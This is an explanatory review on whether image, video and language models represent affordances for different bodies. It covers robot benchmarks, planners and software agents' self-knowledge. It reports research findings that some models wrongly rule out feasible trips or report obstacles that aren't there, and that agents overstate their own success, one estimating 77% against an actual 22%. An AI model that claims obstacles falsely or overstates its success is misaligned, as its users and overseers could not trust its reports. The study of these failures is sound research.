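Flux Kontext sometimes failed to add the hand, but its attention map still highlighted a plausible place for it. The researchers take this as evidence that the map comes from the model's internal knowledge and doesn't just follow a hand the model has already drawn. These failures also show that attention in the right place isn't enough to produce the hand. Testing whether the map influences where the hand goes would require moving the attention to another part of the knife and seeing whether the hand moves too.

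### Combining the two

The researchers combined both models without further training, in four steps:

1. Flux Kontext's attention to the object's name locates the object, and the program crops DINOv3's features to that area.
2. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the features vary, splits the object into candidate parts.
3. The program selects the component that best overlaps the attention map for the verb, using normalised scanpath saliency.
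4. It combines that component with the verb's map to produce the final prediction.

For the verb "hold" and a knife, the map might be a blurred patch around the handle, and the selected component would sharpen that patch to the handle's shape.

The table compares the results on AGD20K with those of three trained methods. Cross-View-AG and LOCATE learned from pictures of people using objects, and AffordanceLLM learned from labelled regions.

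| Method | KL divergence (lower is better) | Similarity | Normalised scanpath saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb attention alone | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Verb attention and DINOv3 parts | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |
| Cross-View-AG | 1.787 | 0.285 | 0.829 |
| LOCATE | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |
| AffordanceLLM | 1.463 | 0.377 | 1.070 |

Adding the parts improved all three scores. The combination did better than Cross-View-AG and worse than LOCATE on every measure, so the paper fairly describes it as competitive with weakly supervised methods. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the parts, because cropping to the object may also have helped by removing background. Testing the crop without the parts would separate the two effects.

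"Training-free" means only that the method adds no training for this task. Flux had already learned from a large collection of images and captions, probably including many pictures of people holding and using things. It could have learned where hands usually go from those pictures, much as other methods learn this from contact points in videos.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that video generators could provide both kinds of information, because generating a plausible interaction requires 3D shape and movement, but they did not test any. The video models in *MiraBench* often showed the same outcome after the researchers corrupted the robot's commands, so a model can generate a familiar interaction without representing the conditions for its success.

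### Whose affordances do the labels describe?

The AGD20K labels and the Amsterdam judgements both describe what a human body can do. A network that matched them perfectly would be wrong about a wheeled robot, which cannot climb a staircase that a person can. Nor would the match show that the staircase affords anything to the network itself. Without a body or a policy, the network cannot act, so it can at most encode knowledge of what people can do.

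Even for people, the labels are judgements made from a photograph, not records of attempts, so someone may label a lake swimmable without knowing how cold it is. As with a probe trained on only one robot, a network can match the labels by recognising features of the scene, such as deep water or a smooth road, without relating them to a body.

The prompts for Flux Kontext name an agent as well as an object and a verb, so a researcher could easily vary the body. They could ask the model to add a hand that lifts a mug, and then a suction cup that lifts the same mug. If the map for "lift" moved from the handle to a smooth part of the side, it would depend on the body doing the lifting. If it stayed on the handle, it would more likely reflect how people usually pick up mugs.

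## What do language models know about what a body can do?

An experimenter can change the body a language model is asked about just by editing a sentence in the prompt. If the prompt describes a robot 75 cm wide and a doorway 60 cm wide, a model can answer that the robot won't fit.

A language model's answer about a described robot can show that it knows what that robot can do, but not that it knows what it can do itself. Language models also run as software agents that edit files, send emails and fill in web forms. What such an agent can do depends on its software and its own skill. A model could know a lot about described bodies and little about its own abilities, so the two need separate tests.

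### A boundary at the size of the human body

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, asked people which of 24 objects afford each of 14 everyday actions, such as grasping or sitting. They recorded the percentage of people who accepted each action for each object, and measured how similar these percentages were between neighbouring size groups. The similarity was above 0.45 for most neighbouring groups, but fell to about zero between the group averaging 77 cm and the group averaging 146 cm. They also compared individual objects and found the drop at about 104 cm. Smaller objects mostly afforded actions with the hands, and larger ones afforded sitting or standing.

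The boundary also depended on the body people imagined having. When a new group imagined being as small as a cat, the boundary moved towards smaller objects. When another group imagined being as large as an elephant, it seemed to move towards larger ones, but this shift was not statistically significant.

The researchers then gave language models the same task, with the objects' names in place of pictures, and ran each model 20 times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a dip in similarity at the same place as people. The dip was statistically significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) but not quite for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two older and smaller models, GPT-2 and BERT, showed no clear dip. In its assessment of the paper's first version (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the journal called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete.

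Much stronger models have replaced all four, so the size of the dip is weak evidence about current systems. But the result shows that a model can learn the boundary from text. It could do so without comparing any object with a body, because people often write about grasping bottles and sitting on beds, and rarely about grasping beds. Giving the model the cat's or the elephant's body in the prompt would help to test whether it makes that comparison. If it had learned only which verbs go with which nouns, the boundary would stay at about a metre.

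### Robots that scoop, push and cut

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) varied the robot's body in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*. They described six small cylindrical robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the latest public models from their makers in September 2025. One robot could scoop up objects that weighed less than 1 kg and were no wider than 30 cm. The others could push, lift, cut, pick or collect. They described a seventh robot as a humanoid with the same capabilities as a human. Given real and generated images of 100 kinds of object, each model listed what the robot could do with the objects shown.

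The researchers compared these lists with human labels using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

For the humanoid, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. Gemini did best on the other robots, averaging 0.50, which means two errors for every correct answer. Most of the errors were misses, where the model left out something the robot could do. If all the errors were misses, a score of 0.50 would mean that the model had found only a third of the labelled affordances.

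Two robots were exceptions. One could lift only objects above its own body, but GPT-5 and Claude often listed objects on the ground as ones it could lift. This test had only 11 labelled examples, all of a single object. The other robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models also listed screwdrivers and paint pots as things it could cut.

A model can leave an action off a list without classifying it as impossible, so the misses may not reflect the conservative bias that Jones and colleagues infer. The models often wrote that the humanoid could throw a ball or squeeze a toy. These answers were plausible, but the labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting, so a model that wrote "throw" and left out "push" got a miss. This happened much less with the other robots, whose descriptions named a specific mechanism. Mentioning the robot's task in the prompt also raised the scores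 by 0.03 to 0.1 in a preliminary test. A yes-or-no question about each object and action would show more clearly which actions the models classify as possible.

The models did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction materials, as one would expect if they rely on descriptions and pictures of people handling things. But all three recognised pushing more often for the robot built to push than for the humanoid, so a clear description can partly make up for a lack of familiar examples.

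### Knowing the body but misjudging the building

Whether a robot can fit through a doorway depends on the robot's width and the doorway's width. *CapNav* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the robot's width in the prompt, and the model has to work out the doorway's width from a video. The benchmark covers 45 scanned indoor spaces and five bodies. For each task, the model watches a tour of the building, reads the agent's dimensions and abilities, and decides whether the agent can get from one place to another. It also has to give a route or explain why the trip is impossible.

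Su and colleagues tested 13 models in November 2025. The table gives the scores of the two best, out of 100.

| Body | Tasks it can complete | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult without mobility limitations | 100% | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| Four-legged robot, can't open doors or use lifts | 97% | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Sweeping robot | 57% | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| Wheelchair user | 48% | 65.5 | 64.8 |
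| Humanoid robot, can't use stairs and needs 0.9 m of clearance | 22% | 54.5 | 47.0 |

Overall, Gemini scored 67.2 and GPT-5 Pro 66.4. Four people who tried 20 tasks each averaged 60.6, and the best of them scored 74.8.

The differences between bodies partly reflect the scoring. A model that always answered "yes" would be right about every trip for the adult but only 22% of trips for the humanoid. The four-legged robot can complete nearly every task, so its low scores must have another cause. A quarter of the score depends on explaining why trips are impossible, which may explain the low scores, since a model that wrongly rules out a trip has no correct reason to give.

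The researchers' analysis of 1,500 answers is more informative about affordances. Only ten answers contradicted the description of the body, all from smaller open models. Most of the mistakes were about the building. The most common error, in 659 answers, was a route that had the wrong start or end or connected places that weren't linked. In 418 answers the model reported obstacles that weren't there, and in 191 it overlooked a space that was too tight.

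All 13 models were better at detecting stairs than narrow passages or a lack of room to turn. In a small follow-up, fine-tuning an open model on similar tasks raised its score from 45 to 55, but the tuned model often classified passable gaps as too narrow. *Embodied4C* (2025) tested ten models on driving a car, flying a drone and controlling a robot arm, and also found that reasoning about space and time limited performance most.

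### How much comes from the words alone?

A vision-language model can sometimes choose the right action without using the image. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested this with 19 objects that have moving parts, such as doors, drawers and buttons. GPT-5 had to choose an action from a list. Always choosing the most common answer would be right for 10 of the 19 objects.

| Information in the prompt | Correct with the image | Correct without the image |
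|---|---|---|
| Object's name and the part's location | 10 | 11 |
| Object's name and the part's name | 13 | 17 |
| Object's name, the part's name and its location | 17 | 17 |

The model did better than a constant answer only when the prompt named the part. In this set, parts with the same name always went with the same action, so a name such as "hinged door" was enough to determine the answer. By contrast, GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, fell from 16 correct to 9 when Sattigeri removed the image but kept the part's name and location. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test had only 19 objects and one attempt at each.

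Adding the type of joint and the direction of movement did not help. GPT-5's score with the image fell from 17 to 15, and the other two models also did worse. If the models had been working out how each part moves, this information should have been useful.

Scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 18% of questions exactly right, compared with 81 to 85% for people. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did worse than people when the questions included distractors. The autumn 2025 models tested in *CapNav* beat the average person on a different task, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

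### Listing actions before predicting their results

A planner can use a language model's knowledge of affordances to shorten its search. SayCan used value functions to estimate success, but in their tabletop experiments Khetarpal and colleagues relied on a language model throughout. The model first listed the actions possible in the current state, then predicted the results of only those actions.

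The task was to move coloured blocks close together with a simulated robot arm. From each real state, the planner ran four simulations, following random actions for up to ten imagined states in search of a reward. In the "full model" version, the language model predicted the result of any action the planner tried. In a third version, a program supplied a perfect list of afforded actions. The table gives the averages for three blocks over four random seeds.

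| Version | Simulations needed to find a reward | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | none found within 4 | 40 | not finished within 10 |
| Language model lists the actions | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Program lists the actions perfectly | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The planner found a reward only when the language model listed the actions first. This didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, because writing the lists also takes calls. With a perfect list in place of the language model's, the planner needed about as many simulations but finished the task in two steps rather than five.

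With only four seeds, the difference between 2.75 and 2.5 simulations amounts to a single simulation across all runs. The advantage over the full model is clearer, and it persisted with more blocks. With five blocks, the average reward in the test environment rose from 0.79 to 1.56. With seven, it rose from −0.84 to 0.21, though the standard deviation was 0.62, so some runs probably still had negative reward.

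In these experiments, the prompt gave the language model the main rules about which blocks are movable and where they can go, and the model only had to apply them to a description of the table. The experiments therefore don't test whether the model knew what a gripper can do. The rules also cover only preconditions, and would be the same for a gripper too weak to lift the blocks.

### What takes the place of a body in software?

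In an appendix, Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to provide dinner but can't order a delivery if it has no phone or internet access. A software agent uses tools such as a web browser or an email program much as a body uses limbs. Its permissions determine which files and accounts it can change, and it can act on the buttons and fields on a screen.

The distinctions from the doorway example also apply here. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete an old file from a shared folder, and the action is "click Delete now".

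| Situation | Availability of "click Delete now" | Achievable success | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, careful agent | yes | near 1 | near 1 |
| Full access, agent that often picks the wrong file | yes | near 1 | low |
| Read-only account | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Button inside a closed menu, agent that opens the menu first | no | near 1 | near 1 |

An agent with a read-only account is like the wide robot. It can click the delete button, but the request will fail. If the goal is only to get rid of the file, the agent might still achieve it by asking the folder's owner to delete it.

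Instructions also limit what a software agent should do, but unlike a narrow doorway, they don't make an action impossible. If an engineer writes "never delete files" in the prompt but leaves the account with full access, the agent can still delete files. A test of whether an agent knows its affordances has to distinguish forbidden actions from impossible ones, because an agent that answers "I can't delete that" might mean either that it was told not to or that it lacks access.

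A software agent can find out some of its abilities more easily than a robot can, because engineers usually give it a written list of its tools. But it may discover what it has permission to do only when a request fails, and an agent that works from screenshots has to find the buttons by sight. The program-writing method of Cherif and colleagues addresses this last problem.

Software also makes Warren's remedy easy to apply. An engineer can take away one tool, leave the tasks and files unchanged, and ask the agent again which tasks it can complete. If its answers stay the same, it is judging the tasks without considering its own tools. The engineer could also take away a permission that the prompt doesn't mention and count how many requests fail before the agent's answers change.

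### Do agents know how often they will succeed?

Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested more directly whether language models can predict their own success, which is policy success in the table above. Every model tested was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

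Agents can still be overconfident after they finish a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed their finished work and estimated the chance that they had succeeded. In the worst case, Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. Prompting the agents to look for faults made their estimates more accurate but still too high.

An overconfident agent can do badly even if it makes sensible use of its estimates. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1. An agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time expects to gain 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 per task, so it accepts the work. If it actually succeeds 22% of the time, it loses an average of 0.56 per task. Barkan found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic.

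Subtracting 55 percentage points from every estimate would correct the average, but it wouldn't help the agent choose between tasks. To choose well, it needs to give higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures this ability in two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, playing a text game about household chores. Before any training to predict success, the models' confidence separated easier tasks from harder ones fairly well, with ROC-AUC scores of 0.88 and 0.74.

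Separating successful from failed attempts at the *same* task was harder. Confidence scored 0.65 for both models, while the number of steps taken so far scored 0.75 and 0.68. At the first step, confidence was no better than chance. Confidence therefore gave some indication of which tasks were difficult, but it added little to the step count in showing whether a particular attempt was going well.

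We can't tell from these figures whether agents misjudge their tools or their skill. An agent that estimates 77% might be roughly right about what the best possible policy could do with the same tools, and wrong only about its own ability. Running a much stronger agent with the same tools and permissions would help separate the two. If it completed about 77% of the tasks, the first agent's estimates would be a reasonable guide to achievable success, though far too high for its own policy.

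### Does perceiving an affordance require a body?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that things appear graspable or climbable only to an agent with a body that can grasp or climb. Without such a body, they write, "these distinctions do not exist as meaningful features". In the enactive view, perceiving means knowing how one's own movements change what one senses. For example, a person learns what a surface feels like by moving a hand across it, and the changes in what they feel depend on the hand.

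They also argue that learning to predict is not enough. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow will follow green, but it has no basis for deciding what to do if the light breaks. An agent that has learned by acting can try something and see whether it works.

Attaching a language model to a robot may not answer this argument. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) calls such robots "weakly embodied" because the model usually sends simple commands, such as a gripper position, and makes little use of the body's mechanics. The paper compares a robot that learns from recordings of a human operator to the passive kitten in the carousel. Unlike the kitten, the robot may receive the motor commands, but it still can't choose which actions to try.

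The reply is that text and video contain much of the same structure because people with bodies produced them. Feng and colleagues conclude this from their results and argue that a model can derive the boundary at body size from language alone. If so, a model should know most about human bodies and familiar objects, and less about unusual robots.

The evidence on described bodies supports the reply. GPT-5 often chose the right action from a part's name, and the models in *CapNav* almost never lost track of a wheelchair user's or a robot's limits. The advantage of food and sports equipment over construction materials is also consistent with the reply. A supporter of the enactive view could answer that a model which describes what a wheelchair user can do still perceives no affordances of its own. That distinction is fair, but a supporter who relies on it gives up the claim that a system without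 a body can't tell what is climbable from what isn't.

Evidence from models that have to act is less favourable to the reply. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), nine vision-language models controlled a simulated human body, and none solved the benchmark. The paper suggests that the models treat their own limbs as "just more pixels" and never learn to predict the consequences of moving them. However, the simulation gave them no sense of touch, so they had to work out what their body was doing from the body's camera, and a person with numb limbs would also struggle. The paper also doesn't compare the models with policies trained for the task, so it can't show whether they failed because they had no body during training or only because they hadn't practised with this one.

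*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a weakness that looks like the one the enactive view predicts. It compares how models and people relate abstract concepts to the senses, movement and other kinds of experience. Larger models in the same family agreed more closely with people about the senses, but not reliably about movement. For Qwen3, agreement about the senses rose from 0.32 to 0.81 between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, while agreement about movement fell from 0.54 to 0.38. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on movement, while a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored 0.69. Neither model has a body, so something else must explain the difference between them.

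The video models that showed a grasp succeeding after it had been spoiled fit Rafiee and Sutton's traffic-light example, because they continued a familiar pattern when the action no longer supported it. But Zhao and colleagues reduced such errors by training on recorded failures, without letting the model choose any actions, so the content of the recordings mattered even for a passive learner.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. Such an agent would make a good test case because engineers can copy it exactly. Suppose one copy spends an hour trying out unfamiliar tools, and a second copy reads the complete record of what the first did and saw. If the model's weights don't change, both copies end up with the same text in context and should make the same predictions about what they can do. The difference between acting and observing, which mattered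 for the kittens, shouldn't matter for these copies.

Acting could still help by letting the agent decide what to try. Barkan found that some models became less overconfident and made better decisions after seeing their own failures in the prompt. To test whether the choice of attempts matters, an engineer could give one copy of a model the record of its own trials, and another copy an equally long record of trials chosen by a different agent with the same tools. If the first copy then predicted its limits more accurately, choosing its own trials would have helped it collect better evidence. If the two did equally well, a good record would be enough, even if another agent had chosen the trials.
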